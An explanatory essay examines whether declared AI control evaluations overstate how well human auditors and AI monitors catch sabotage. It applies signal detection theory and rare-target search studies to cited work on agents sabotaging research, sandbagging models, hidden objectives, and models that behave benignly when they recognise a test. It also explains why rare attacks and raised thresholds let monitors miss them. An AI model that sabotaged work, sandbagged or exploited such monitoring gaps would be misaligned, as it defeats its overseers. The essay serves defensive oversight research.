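# Do AI control evaluations overstate monitor performance when auditors know an attack is present?

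## How monitors are tested, and what their auditors know

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, writing code and running commands, and uses the results of each step to decide what to do next. AI companies increasingly use agents for their own engineering and research. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes agents that write code, run experiments and help to train and evaluate other models, sometimes with access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). An agent with that much access could do serious damage if it worked against its developer, for instance by corrupting an experiment while seeming to carry it out faithfully. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang et al., 2026) notes that current models do not appear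 to commit sabotage on their own, though some have shown signs of covertly underperforming. Researchers in the field of AI control look for safeguards that would hold even if an agent were deliberately trying to cause harm.

One such safeguard is a monitor, a person or AI model that reviews an agent's work and flags what looks suspicious. An auditor, also a person or a model, examines one piece of work closely to judge whether the agent sabotaged it. AI companies use the two in sequence. Developers often run cheap AI monitors over most activity and keep stronger ones for riskier work, as Charnock and colleagues report. Filters may then discard some of the flags, and the rest go to an automated or human reviewer, often after the agent has acted. Human review has had little testing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated that stage.

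Researchers cannot learn from ordinary operation how well the chain would work against a saboteur, because nobody can count the attacks that everyone missed. They therefore stage attacks of their own. Reviewers usually know they are taking part in an exercise, and often know how many attacks to expect, whereas attacks in routine review would be rare and unannounced. Reviewers may therefore detect a higher share of attacks in the exercise than they would in routine review.

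### What a reviewer has to read

The simplest record of an agent's work is a transcript, which gives the task and then every command and its output in order. Some transcripts also include the model's reasoning, the text it writes to itself before acting. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested a range of AI monitors on runs by OpenAI's GPT-5. On average, the monitors caught 52% of side tasks when they couldn't see the reasoning and 80% when they could.

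In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, auditors received the research question, the reason for asking it, the computing budget, the final report, the code and results, and a log of file changes and terminal commands. The log left out the researcher's private thinking and conversations with coding agents.

Any such record contains many bugs, dead ends and doubtful choices that are not sabotage, so an auditor who finds a flaw still has to infer from the files whether it was deliberate. The study's instructions defined sabotage as a deliberate action that would lead the experiment to an incorrect main result. They excluded messy iteration, mistakes the researcher had caught, and reasonable errors too small to change the conclusion.

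### The steps of a control evaluation

A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would hold against a hostile agent. *Simulated Control Evaluations* (Olmo, Zhang and Tracy, 2026) describes the basic method. Evaluators replace the ordinary agent with one configured to pursue a harmful objective while it does legitimate work, then measure how often its attacks succeed and how often a monitor catches them.

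For example, Shenoy and colleagues used a human researcher as a stand-in for a capable AI saboteur. A neutral "gray team" chose ten new research questions in AI safety and set the budgets and rules. The "red team", a single researcher, carried out each project honestly, then repeated nine of them with the aim of changing the main conclusion, which produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. The researcher also described each sabotage to the gray team as an answer key. The "blue team", 25 human auditors, received records at random, and no auditor saw two records from the same project. Auditors had 90 minutes of active work per audit, with AI assistance, and ended by estimating the probability of sabotage from 0% to 100%.

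Turning those numbers into flags requires a threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the auditors flagged 30 of the 55 audits of sabotaged work, a detection rate of 55%. They also flagged 17 of the 49 audits of honest work, a false-alarm rate of 35%. Lowering the threshold to 30% raises the detection rate to 82% and the false-alarm rate to 73%. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer could catch all the sabotage by flagging every audit.

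A reviewer's *criterion* is how suspicious a case must seem before the reviewer flags it. *Discriminability* is how well the reviewer can tell attacks from harmless work, whatever the criterion. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the chance that a random attack gets a higher suspicion score than a random harmless case. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and these auditors reached 0.59. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks. At the 50% threshold, it was 64% (30 of 47).

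Tests of AI monitors follow the same pattern, but less formally. METR gave an agent a main task and a second, secret one. It gave the monitor only the main task, the transcript and an instruction to look for work that nobody had assigned. The monitor scored each run from 0 to 1. METR then set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of runs without a side task, and counted how many runs with a side task scored above it. Fixing the false-alarm rate makes detection rates comparable, but the threshold is imprecise because only about six of the 120 runs without a side task determine where it falls.

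### Four levels of knowledge

In the cases below, an engineer reviews code changes submitted by agents. One change contains a planted flaw that would spoil a later experiment. The code is the same in every case, and only the engineer's knowledge varies.

At the lowest level of awareness, the engineer doesn't know that anyone plants test cases. The engineer is deciding whether a change works and is fit to merge, with forty more in the queue, and assumes that an odd line has an innocent explanation. That is usually correct, because agents often write odd lines.

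Now suppose the company announces that it sometimes adds test cases to the queue, without saying when. The engineer still assumes each change is ordinary work, but has a reason to keep sabotage in mind because any miss may be counted. If that makes the engineer more careful, the same extra care applies to real attacks, so the measured rate is a fair estimate of routine performance for as long as the company keeps the programme going.

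The task changes more sharply when the company gives the engineer twenty changes to review in an afternoon and says that half of them contain an attack. The engineer can then sort the changes by comparing them with one another, and someone who has flagged only two of the first fifteen has reason to look again. (Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged and that they should treat assignments as independent, which discourages counting but still has auditors start from even odds.) The stated share also affects how likely sabotage is once the engineer finds a clue. Suppose an oddity appears ten times as often in sabotaged code as in honest code. Finding it raises the probability of sabotage from 50% to 91%, but from one in a thousand to only about 1%. An engineer who reasons correctly in both settings would flag the change in the afternoon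 session and might well approve it during ordinary work.

At the highest level of knowledge, somebody tells the engineer that this change contains an attack, and the engineer only has to find it. Engineers who know this keep searching until they find something, instead of stopping when they lose patience. The false-alarm rate can't be computed because there are no harmless cases.

Experiments on code review suggest that these differences are large. In one summarised in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), developers often missed a common and easily spotted vulnerability, but a significant portion of other developers found it when the researchers told them that the change contained one. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) ran an online experiment with 150 participants, most of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Asking reviewers to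 focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in the code, so reviewers probably didn't miss vulnerabilities because they didn't know what to look for.

These results transfer only loosely to sabotage by AI agents. Braz and colleagues varied the instruction but not the share of flawed changes. Volunteers in an online experiment also know they are being studied, so even the uninstructed group differed from unsuspecting reviewers at work. Detection can also rise either because reviewers read more closely or because they flag things more readily, and only the false-alarm rate can distinguish the two.

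### Who might recognise the test

Human auditors usually know about a test because the organisers tell them. If the organisers didn't, the auditors would probably guess from the special session and the unfamiliar interface.

An AI monitor can tell that it is being tested only from its instructions, the transcript and what it learned in training about how tests tend to look. METR's instruction to its monitors mentions neither a test nor a share of attacks, and a company could use much the same wording in daily operation. A model might still recognise an artificial task from the transcript. The effect is less obvious than with human auditors, because the researchers set the threshold for flagging a run. If recognition raises the scores of honest and sabotaged runs alike, a threshold set on honest test runs rises too, and the detection rate in the test stays about the same. But if the company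 then used that threshold for ordinary work, where scores are lower, the monitor would miss more attacks. The company could avoid this by resetting the threshold on ordinary traffic.

Whether the agent under test knows it is being evaluated matters little in a control evaluation. The evaluators have already instructed it to attack, so, as Olmo and colleagues observe, they do not need to conceal the evaluation from it. Concealment matters when developers want to learn whether an agent would misbehave without such an instruction. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness, the recognition that it is being tested, may try to appear benign during the test and act differently after release, which would make the agent look safer than it is. This problem is separate from that of a reviewer recognising a test, which makes the oversight look better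 than it is, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Two meanings of "blinded"

Studies of AI auditing mostly use "blinded" in the same sense as drug trials, where patients know they are in a trial but not whether they got the drug.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a game in which a red team prepared five models, some of which concealed their abilities on certain tests ("sandbagging"), and a blue team tried to identify them. The blue team did not know which models were sandbagging or how the red team had trained them. It did know that it was playing a game with a referee, a limit of 160 person-hours for the first phase, and a rule that to win it must catch every sandbagger without accusing a harmless model. In that phase it judged one of the five models correctly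 and put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless ones. Knowing that there was something to find may have made the team too suspicious, but the red team had also deliberately trained misleading quirks into two of the harmless models, which may be enough to explain the result, and there was no unsuspecting team for comparison.

In the "blind auditing game" in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams investigated a single model, knowing that something was wrong with it but not what. Three of them found the hidden objective. The teams were in the same position as an engineer who is told that a specific change contains an attack. The game included no model without a hidden objective, so its result can't show how often such teams would wrongly report a problem.

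Forensic laboratories and airport security use "blind test" in a stronger sense, for a test whose subjects believe the test case is ordinary work. By that standard, the studies by Shenoy, Taylor and Anthropic were all declared tests, because their subjects knew they were being tested. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments among the options for outside evaluators at AI companies. An unannounced inspection differs from both kinds of test because staff get no warning but know an inspection has begun once the inspector arrives.

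### The question, stated precisely

The natural comparison is blind insertion, in which organisers place prepared attacks in the ordinary stream of work without marking them. How much does a declared test raise the detection rate compared with blind insertion at a realistic prevalence (the share of reviewed cases that contain an attack)?

A fair comparison between tests and routine review requires the same attacks, reviewers, tools and time in both. Published tests seldom meet this condition. Most work will never get ninety minutes of review per project, with two AI-written audits and unlimited computing, so some of the gap between test and practice would remain even if the auditors didn't know an attack was present. With those conditions held equal, tests and routine review would still differ in whether reviewers know about the test and in how common attacks are, so an experiment that varies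 only one of these answers only part of the question.

"Realistic prevalence" also depends on whether the reviewer sees every record or only those a monitor has flagged. Suppose 100 of 100,000 records contain an attack, and an AI monitor catches 80% of attacks with a 5% false-alarm rate, roughly METR's figures for GPT-5 with its reasoning visible. The monitor would flag 80 attacks and 4,995 harmless records, so about one in 63 flagged records would contain an attack. That is about 16 times the rate in the full set, but still far below one in two.

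Knowing that an attack is present may affect each measure differently. If it only lowers the reviewers' criterion for flagging a record, detection and false alarms rise together and AUROC does not change. If it makes them read more carefully, AUROC should rise. Precision depends on prevalence even when reviewers behave the same way. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that, with the detection and false-alarm rates from their test, precision at the 50% threshold would fall from 64% to 1.6% if only one record in a hundred were sabotaged. They call this an illustration, not a forecast, because auditors with a different prior might behave differently, and then neither rate would apply.

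## What detection theory predicts when attacks are rare

An auditor who expects one sabotaged record in a hundred should require stronger evidence before flagging a record than an auditor who expects fifty. Signal detection theory provides a way to calculate how much stronger that evidence should be and how many attacks the auditor would then miss. Researchers developed the theory in the 1950s from the statistics of decision-making, and David Green and John Swets set it out at length in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). Psychologists have since applied it to people listening for faint tones, radiologists reading scans and guards screening baggage.

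### Two overlapping bell curves

The theory assumes that a reviewer reduces each record to one number, a suspicion score, which is the strength of the evidence for an attack. Scores for honest records vary because some records contain strange bugs and others are tidy, and because the reviewer's attention varies. These scores form a bell curve around a low average. Scores for attacks form a second bell curve around a higher average, and the two curves overlap because a clumsy honest record can look worse than a careful attack.

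Discriminability (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the averages of the attack and honest curves, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for a bell curve's width. At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer can only guess. The criterion is a point on the suspicion scale. The detection rate is the share of the attack curve above it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the honest curve above it.

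Evaluators cannot observe suspicion directly, but they can work backwards from the two rates:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same formula to language models' decisions about when to act.

The encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) shows why the formula is needed by comparing two imaginary people trying to recognise faces they have seen before. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but mistakes 50% of the new ones for old. With equal numbers of old and new faces, the first person is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2. Their memories are equally good, but the second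 person is more willing to say they have seen a face before.

The examples below also use a d′ of 2. For comparison, METR's results with GPT-5 correspond to a d′ of roughly 1.7 when the AI monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning and 2.5 when they could. The human auditors in the sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues had a d′ of about 0.3.

Each criterion gives a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), and AUROC is the area under that curve. A d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, wherever the reviewer sets the criterion.

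### The optimal criterion

A reviewer who has finished reading a record can make two mistakes, flagging harmless work or passing an attack. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the reviewer should flag the record when

P(attack | evidence) × cost of a miss > P(harmless | evidence) × cost of a false alarm

The two probabilities depend on the evidence and on how common attacks are. The *likelihood ratio* measures the evidence alone: it is how many times more probable this evidence would be in an attack than in harmless work. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of an attack after reading equal the likelihood ratio times the odds beforehand, which are p/(1 − p) when the prevalence is p. Substituting this into the inequality gives the optimal rule, which is to flag when

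likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

Landy, in the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the same rule for an "ideal observer", an imaginary decision-maker who uses the evidence as well as possible. For two bell curves of equal width, the rule fixes one point on the suspicion scale, d′/2 + ln(required ratio)/d′ standard deviations above the honest average.

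If a reviewer with a d′ of 2 expects half the records to contain attacks and considers both mistakes equally bad, the required ratio is 1 and the criterion lies midway between the curves, at 1. The reviewer catches 84% of attacks and flags 16% of harmless records. If the same reviewer expects attacks in 1% of records, the required ratio rises to 99 and the criterion to about 3.3. The average attack scores only 2, so most attacks now fall below the criterion. The reviewer catches about 10% of them and flags 0.05% of harmless records.

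| Expected prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Required likelihood ratio | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 84% | 16% |

The strict criterion in the second row is correct if a missed attack and a false alarm are equally bad. Among 10,000 records with 100 attacks, the midway criterion would lead to about 1,590 mistakes, nearly all of them false alarms, and the strict one to about 95. But a reviewer who never flagged anything would make only 100. If a missed attack were no worse than a false alarm, there would be little reason to review the records at all, so that assumption is probably wrong for sabotage.

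When a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the difference exactly offsets the odds and the midway criterion is optimal again. Landy describes the same tension for baggage screeners, who rarely see a bomb but could let one onto a plane. But the consequences for the reviewer may differ from those for the employer. A false alarm can immediately take up a reviewer's afternoon and lose them some goodwill, while a missed attack may never come to light. In a declared test, neither mistake harms anyone, and the scoring rules largely determine which one participants try harder to avoid. The test's incentives can therefore shift the criterion even if the organisers never mention prevalence.

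The fall from 84% to 10% is also larger than most people would show. Landy reports that when experimenters change the prevalence or the payoffs, observers usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call conservatism. A reviewer who moved their criterion only half as far as the formula specifies would catch 44% of attacks with 1.6% false alarms. A fully rational reviewer who regards a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm would have the same rates (third row of the table), so an evaluator could not tell the two reviewers apart from their rates alone.

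The size of the fall also depends on the shape of the curves. Attacks may vary more than honest work, with some obvious and others almost invisible. Suppose the attack curve is twice as wide as the honest one, with the same averages as before. If misses and false alarms are weighted equally, the optimal detection rate falls from 66% to about a quarter as the expected prevalence goes from 50% to 1%. That is still a large drop, but the monitor catches far more attacks at 1% than it would if the curves were equally wide. A dozen attacks are too few to establish which shape is right. AUROC avoids part of this problem because, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes, it requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

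### Precision falls even if the reviewer does not change

Bayes' theorem also gives the precision at any prevalence:

precision = (p × detection rate) / (p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

If a reviewer detects 84% of attacks and falsely flags 16% of harmless records, precision is 84% when half the records contain attacks but about 5% when one in a hundred does, even though the reviewer's ability and decision criterion haven't changed. Among 10,000 records at the lower prevalence, the reviewer correctly flags 84 attacks and wrongly flags about 1,600 harmless records.

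People tend to overlook this effect when they judge how much an alarm means, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out the consequences for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a small network that each day produces a million log records and suffers two attempted intrusions. Each intrusion affects about ten records, so Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions.

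Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. It would then raise one false alarm a day alongside two true ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day, and precision (the share of alarms that are real) would be around 2%. The detection rate has much less effect on precision. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, cutting detection from 100% to 70% lowers precision only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such a system more than missed intrusions do. Several of the detectors in the published tests he reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although the best came close to the target.

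The calculation also applies to AI agents, but the result depends on whether one case is a whole transcript or a single action. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one action in about 5% of harmless transcripts that contain 100 actions. A false-alarm rate quoted per action can therefore be about a hundred times lower than the same monitor's rate per transcript.

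Low precision does not itself lower the detection rate, but it can change how people respond to alarms. Axelsson expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to learn to ignore them all. Nobody had tested this in computer security at the time, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. Even if a company leaves its AI monitor unchanged, its human reviewers could still miss attacks that the monitor flags because they have learned to ignore its alarms.

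### Looking less hard

A reviewer who expects to find nothing may also read less, for example by skipping the log files. This lowers discriminability because the reviewer has less evidence to judge. In the examples so far, the reviewer saw the same evidence at every prevalence and changed only how much of it they required before flagging an attack.

Early hearing experiments give some idea of how much the number of observations could matter. In *Signal Detection by Human Observers*, Swets, Shipley and colleagues played tones against background noise and varied how many times listeners heard each one. When the noise differed each time, discriminability (d′) grew with the square root of the number of observations. By that rule, a reviewer's d′ would fall from 2 to 1 if they made a quarter of the usual observations.

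Code review probably departs from the square-root rule, since rereading the same file adds no new evidence. The experiment included a comparable condition, in which the background noise was identical on every repetition. Swets and colleagues estimated from this condition that about half of the total noise came from the listeners themselves. If the same held for reviewers, unlimited rereading could average out their own lapses but would raise d′ by at most about 40%. Checking another source, such as the command log, could help more.

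In a second experiment, listeners decided after each observation whether to answer or listen again. In theory, the best time to stop depends on the prior probability of a signal, the signal's strength, and the penalties for each mistake and for another observation. The listeners adjusted both their error rates and their number of observations largely in line with the theory. A preliminary comparison suggested that they needed 30% fewer observations than in fixed-length tests to reach the same error rates.

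This means that reviewers can rationally read less when attacks are rare. A reviewer who starts out 99% sure that a record is harmless will soon find that another half-hour of reading isn't worth the time, while one who starts at 50% has to keep reading. A declared test with even odds of an attack may therefore produce more careful reading as well as a lower criterion for flagging an attack.

### Which measures change

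The table shows one reviewer moving from a test where 50% of cases are attacks to work where 1% are. Each of the last three rows shows the same reviewer with only the change described.

| What happens | Detection rate | Precision | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with 50% attacks, d′ of 2, midway criterion | 84% | 84% | 0.92 | 64% |
| Prevalence falls to 1%, reviewer unchanged | 84% | 5% | 0.92 | 64% |
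| Prevalence falls to 1%, criterion moves to the equal-cost optimum | 10% | 67% | 0.92 | 64% |
| Prevalence falls to 1%, d′ falls to 1, false-alarm rate stays at 16% | 50% | 3% | 0.76 | 26% |

AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate stay the same when a reviewer's criterion changes. That makes them useful for comparing monitors, but they can hide a serious failure in practice. The reviewer in the third row has an excellent AUROC but misses nine attacks in ten. To tell whether a declared test overstates performance, an evaluator needs the detection and false-alarm rates at the criterion reviewers actually use, along with one of the measures that don't depend on it.

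These measures also require graded judgments, such as the probabilities that Shenoy and colleagues collected. An auditor who rates a record 90% likely to be sabotaged when half of all records are sabotaged should rate the same evidence at about 8% when only 1% are. If auditors adjust every estimate this way, the ranking of the records and the AUROC stay the same. But a record will then pass a 50% threshold only if the auditor would have rated it above 99% when half were sabotaged. Auditors at low prevalence might also write 0% or 1% on almost every record, and the resulting ties would lower the measured AUROC even if the auditors could tell the records apart.

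### AI monitors with fixed and movable criteria

An AI monitor that scores each transcript separately doesn't adjust to how rare attacks are. If a company keeps the same model, instructions and threshold, the criterion doesn't change. The detection and false-alarm rates from the test should then carry over, provided that the real attacks and ordinary work resemble the test cases. Precision, the share of flagged transcripts that contain attacks, would still fall because attacks are rarer.

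The company may itself raise the threshold, though. A 5% false alarm rate produces about 5,000 false alarms in 100,000 transcripts. If staff have time to investigate only about 50 of them, the company will have to raise the threshold until the rate is near 0.05%. For a monitor with a d′ of 2, that cuts detection from 64% to about 10%. A shortage of investigators would then reduce detection as much as a reviewer's belief that attacks are rare.

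Filtering helps later reviewers catch more of the attacks they see. If one transcript in 1,000 contained an attack, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who read everything and weighed misses and false alarms equally would catch only 0.7% of attacks at the optimal criterion. If a monitor's filtering raises the share to one in 63, as in the earlier example, the optimal detection rate for the attacks that reach the reviewer rises to about 14%, provided the reviewer's evidence is independent of the monitor's.

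Some AI monitors decide for themselves whether to flag a case, and their instructions can move the criterion. Laubrock (2026) tested this in *Represented but misread* with six open-weight language models that judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The instructions stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Raising the stated share moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever share was stated. Discriminability changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

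Laubrock also compared the size of each model's shift with the shift an ideal observer would make. Before post-training, the later stages of training that turn a raw language model into an assistant, the models shifted by 6% to 51% of the ideal amount. After post-training, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. Human conservatism is therefore a poor guide to how an AI monitor will respond to a stated attack rate. These were small models, and most performed close to chance or worse on this task, so stronger models reviewing code might behave differently. They also answered in a single word, so the study couldn't show whether a model that reasons before answering would reason less when told that attacks are rare.

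The criterion can also shift without any mention of prevalence. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models on checking restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The evidence of the error was always visible. The study varied only the assistant's account of how it had reached the recommendation and whether each review was labelled with the restaurant it described. When the reviews were unlabelled, adding a detailed account raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. Detection stayed above 99% and d′ hardly changed, so the models had become more inclined to reject recommendations. One model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 98%, while two Claude Opus models changed little.

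A threshold chosen on short, tidy test transcripts may therefore work differently on the longer records of real agents. Chen and colleagues calculated that when half the recommendations are flawed, the detailed account is worth its extra false alarms only if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If one recommendation in a hundred were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as bad.

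## Experiments on searching for rare targets

The calculations above describe a rational reviewer. Psychologists have measured how people actually perform, mostly with visual search, a task in which someone looks through a cluttered picture for a target and answers "present" or "absent". Researchers can change how many pictures contain a target while keeping everything else the same. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

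Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the best-known demonstration in 2005, as *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Untrained volunteers looked for tools among other objects in images that imitated X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Each image stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered, so a time limit can't explain the misses.

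The volunteers also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, calls this trade-off between misses and false alarms characteristic of a shift in criterion, though he doesn't think the shift explains the whole effect. The shift was smaller than would be optimal under detection theory. An ideal observer who starts with 93% detection and 7% false alarms and weighs both errors equally would catch only about 47% of targets at a prevalence of 1%, whereas the volunteers caught 70%.

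Such experiments rely on untrained people because few radiologists have time to read 2,000 extra images, and at a prevalence of 1%, those images contain only 20 targets.

### The pooled evidence

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search task with rare targets to one in which 40% to 60% of the displays contained a target. "Rare" could mean that 1% to 30% of displays contained a target, but the figure was mostly between 2% and 5%.

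The researchers expressed every difference as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. The criterion was stricter at low prevalence by a *g* of 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect for psychology. Discriminability was lower by 0.13, but the interval ranged from a drop of 0.37 to a rise of 0.11, so the pooled data show no reliable change. If auditors behave the same way, the AUROC should be roughly the same in routine review as in a test with frequent attacks, but the detection rate should differ.

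The figure of 1.80 can't be read as a distance on the suspicion scale or converted into a miss rate. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which misses rose from about 10% to between 30% and 40%. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, but the estimate of its average size may be too high. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can happen when disappointing results stay unpublished, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

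The criterion moved about 0.97 further on the same scale when participants learned after every display whether they had answered correctly. At low prevalence, nearly all of this feedback confirms a correct "absent", so people learn that "absent" is a safe answer. In experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the prevalence effect appeared only when participants received feedback. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect for workplaces where people seldom find out whether they were right.

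Without feedback, the criterion can move the other way. When people sort items that vary gradually between two categories, and one category becomes rare, they tend to count more borderline items as members of the rare category. The visual search studies have not reliably produced this reversal.

### Mammograms slipped into routine work

The experiment closest to a comparison of declared and blind tests took place in a Boston hospital's breast-screening service. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, chose 100 mammograms, 50 with biopsy-confirmed cancers and 50 from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two more years. They gave each case a fictitious name and record, then added the cases one at a time to the hospital's regular screening queue over nine months. Fourteen breast-imaging specialists read the queue, and each inserted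 case went to only one of them. The insertions raised the share of women with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%.

The radiologists had consented to take part in a study, so they presumably knew that test cases might come, like the engineer in the code-review example whose company has announced that it sometimes adds test cases to the queue. None of the radiologists reported recognising a test case. The researchers revealed one only if a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on it.

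Nine months after the last insertion, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. Half of the cases showed cancer, and the six knew they were in a study.

| Setting | Cases with cancer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening, cases unmarked | About 1% | 70% | 20% | 1.4 |
| Laboratory session | 50% | 88% | 27% | 1.8 |

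The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six. The miss rate was still higher in the clinic when the researchers compared only the six people who took part in both settings, and when they dropped cases that someone had read twice. The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

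The last column of the table gives d′, calculated from the published rates with the earlier formula. False alarms fell from 27% to 20%. If only the criterion had moved, detection should have fallen from 88% to about 83%, but it fell to 70%. The radiologists therefore seem also to have become worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, perhaps because they looked less thoroughly. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, also take these data to mean that low prevalence reduced discriminability. This differs from the pooled laboratory result, but the estimate is rough, because with 15 of 50 cancers missed, the true miss rate in the clinic could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%.

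Evans and colleagues attribute the gap to prevalence. They argue that greater motivation would have improved readers' performance in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. But the settings also differed in other ways, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study, read all the cases in one sitting, and could raise a false alarm without calling a healthy woman back for more tests.

The researchers considered it impossible to run the experiment needed to separate these causes. Radiologists would notice at once if a tenth of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would need thousands of readings. But the combined effect, here 18 percentage points of detection, still measures how far a declared test with frequent targets overstates routine performance.

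The gap can be larger when the original reader was looking for something else. *Missed and Detected Incidental Breast Cancers on Contrast Enhanced Chest CT* examined 84 breast cancers on chest scans and found that the original radiology reports had missed 64% of them. Three radiologists who knew that the patients were later diagnosed with breast cancer reached accuracies of 81% to 90%. The original readers resemble engineers who are checking whether a code change works and aren't looking for sabotage. The three radiologists also had a very strong hint from hindsight, which contributes to the difference.

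### Studies without the effect, or with the opposite one

Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, asked ten radiologists and ten novices to each search 2,000 lung images for three kinds of lesion. Harmless lesions appeared in 40% of the images, possible early cancers in 8% and cancers in 2%. Novices missed 7% of the harmless lesions, 9% of the possible early cancers and 12% of the cancers, but these differences were too small to be reliable with so few rare lesions. Contrary to the usual pattern, the radiologists missed more of the common harmless lesions (4%) than of either serious kind (under 2% each). Nakashima and colleagues suggest that knowing which lesions are dangerous protected the radiologists from the prevalence effect.

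Two features of the design may also explain the result. Half of all the images contained a lesion, so participants never had reason to expect an image without one. The task was also easy, because the lesions were black, grey or white circles larger than the blood vessels around them, and the radiologists' d′ was about 4.5. When targets are that easy to detect, rarity can do little to reduce detection. An ideal observer with that d′ who weighs misses and false alarms equally would still catch about 89% of targets at a prevalence of 1%.

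People can still miss rare targets when common ones are mixed in. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

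Other null results used a measure that doesn't change when readers shift their criterion. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues had 22 radiologists read the same 30 chest images twice, and varied only the number of abnormal images the radiologists were told to expect. That number was 9, 15, 22 or not given, while the true number was always 15. Health Imaging, in *Radiology*, reported no significant differences in overall AUROC. Even the lowest stated share of abnormal images, 30%, was far higher than in screening.

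A laboratory experiment by David Gur's group in 2003 also found no effect of prevalence on AUROC. Evans and colleagues recount that the group reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence, consistent with a change of criterion. These studies are therefore compatible with a prevalence effect on misses.

In another study by the same group, *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had interpreted in the clinic, mixed with a common set that was new to them. Both sets contained more abnormal cases than ordinary screening does. On average, the radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and their clinical results had varied less from person to person. A declared test could therefore also understate performance,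 for instance if participants take less care when no patient depends on the answer.

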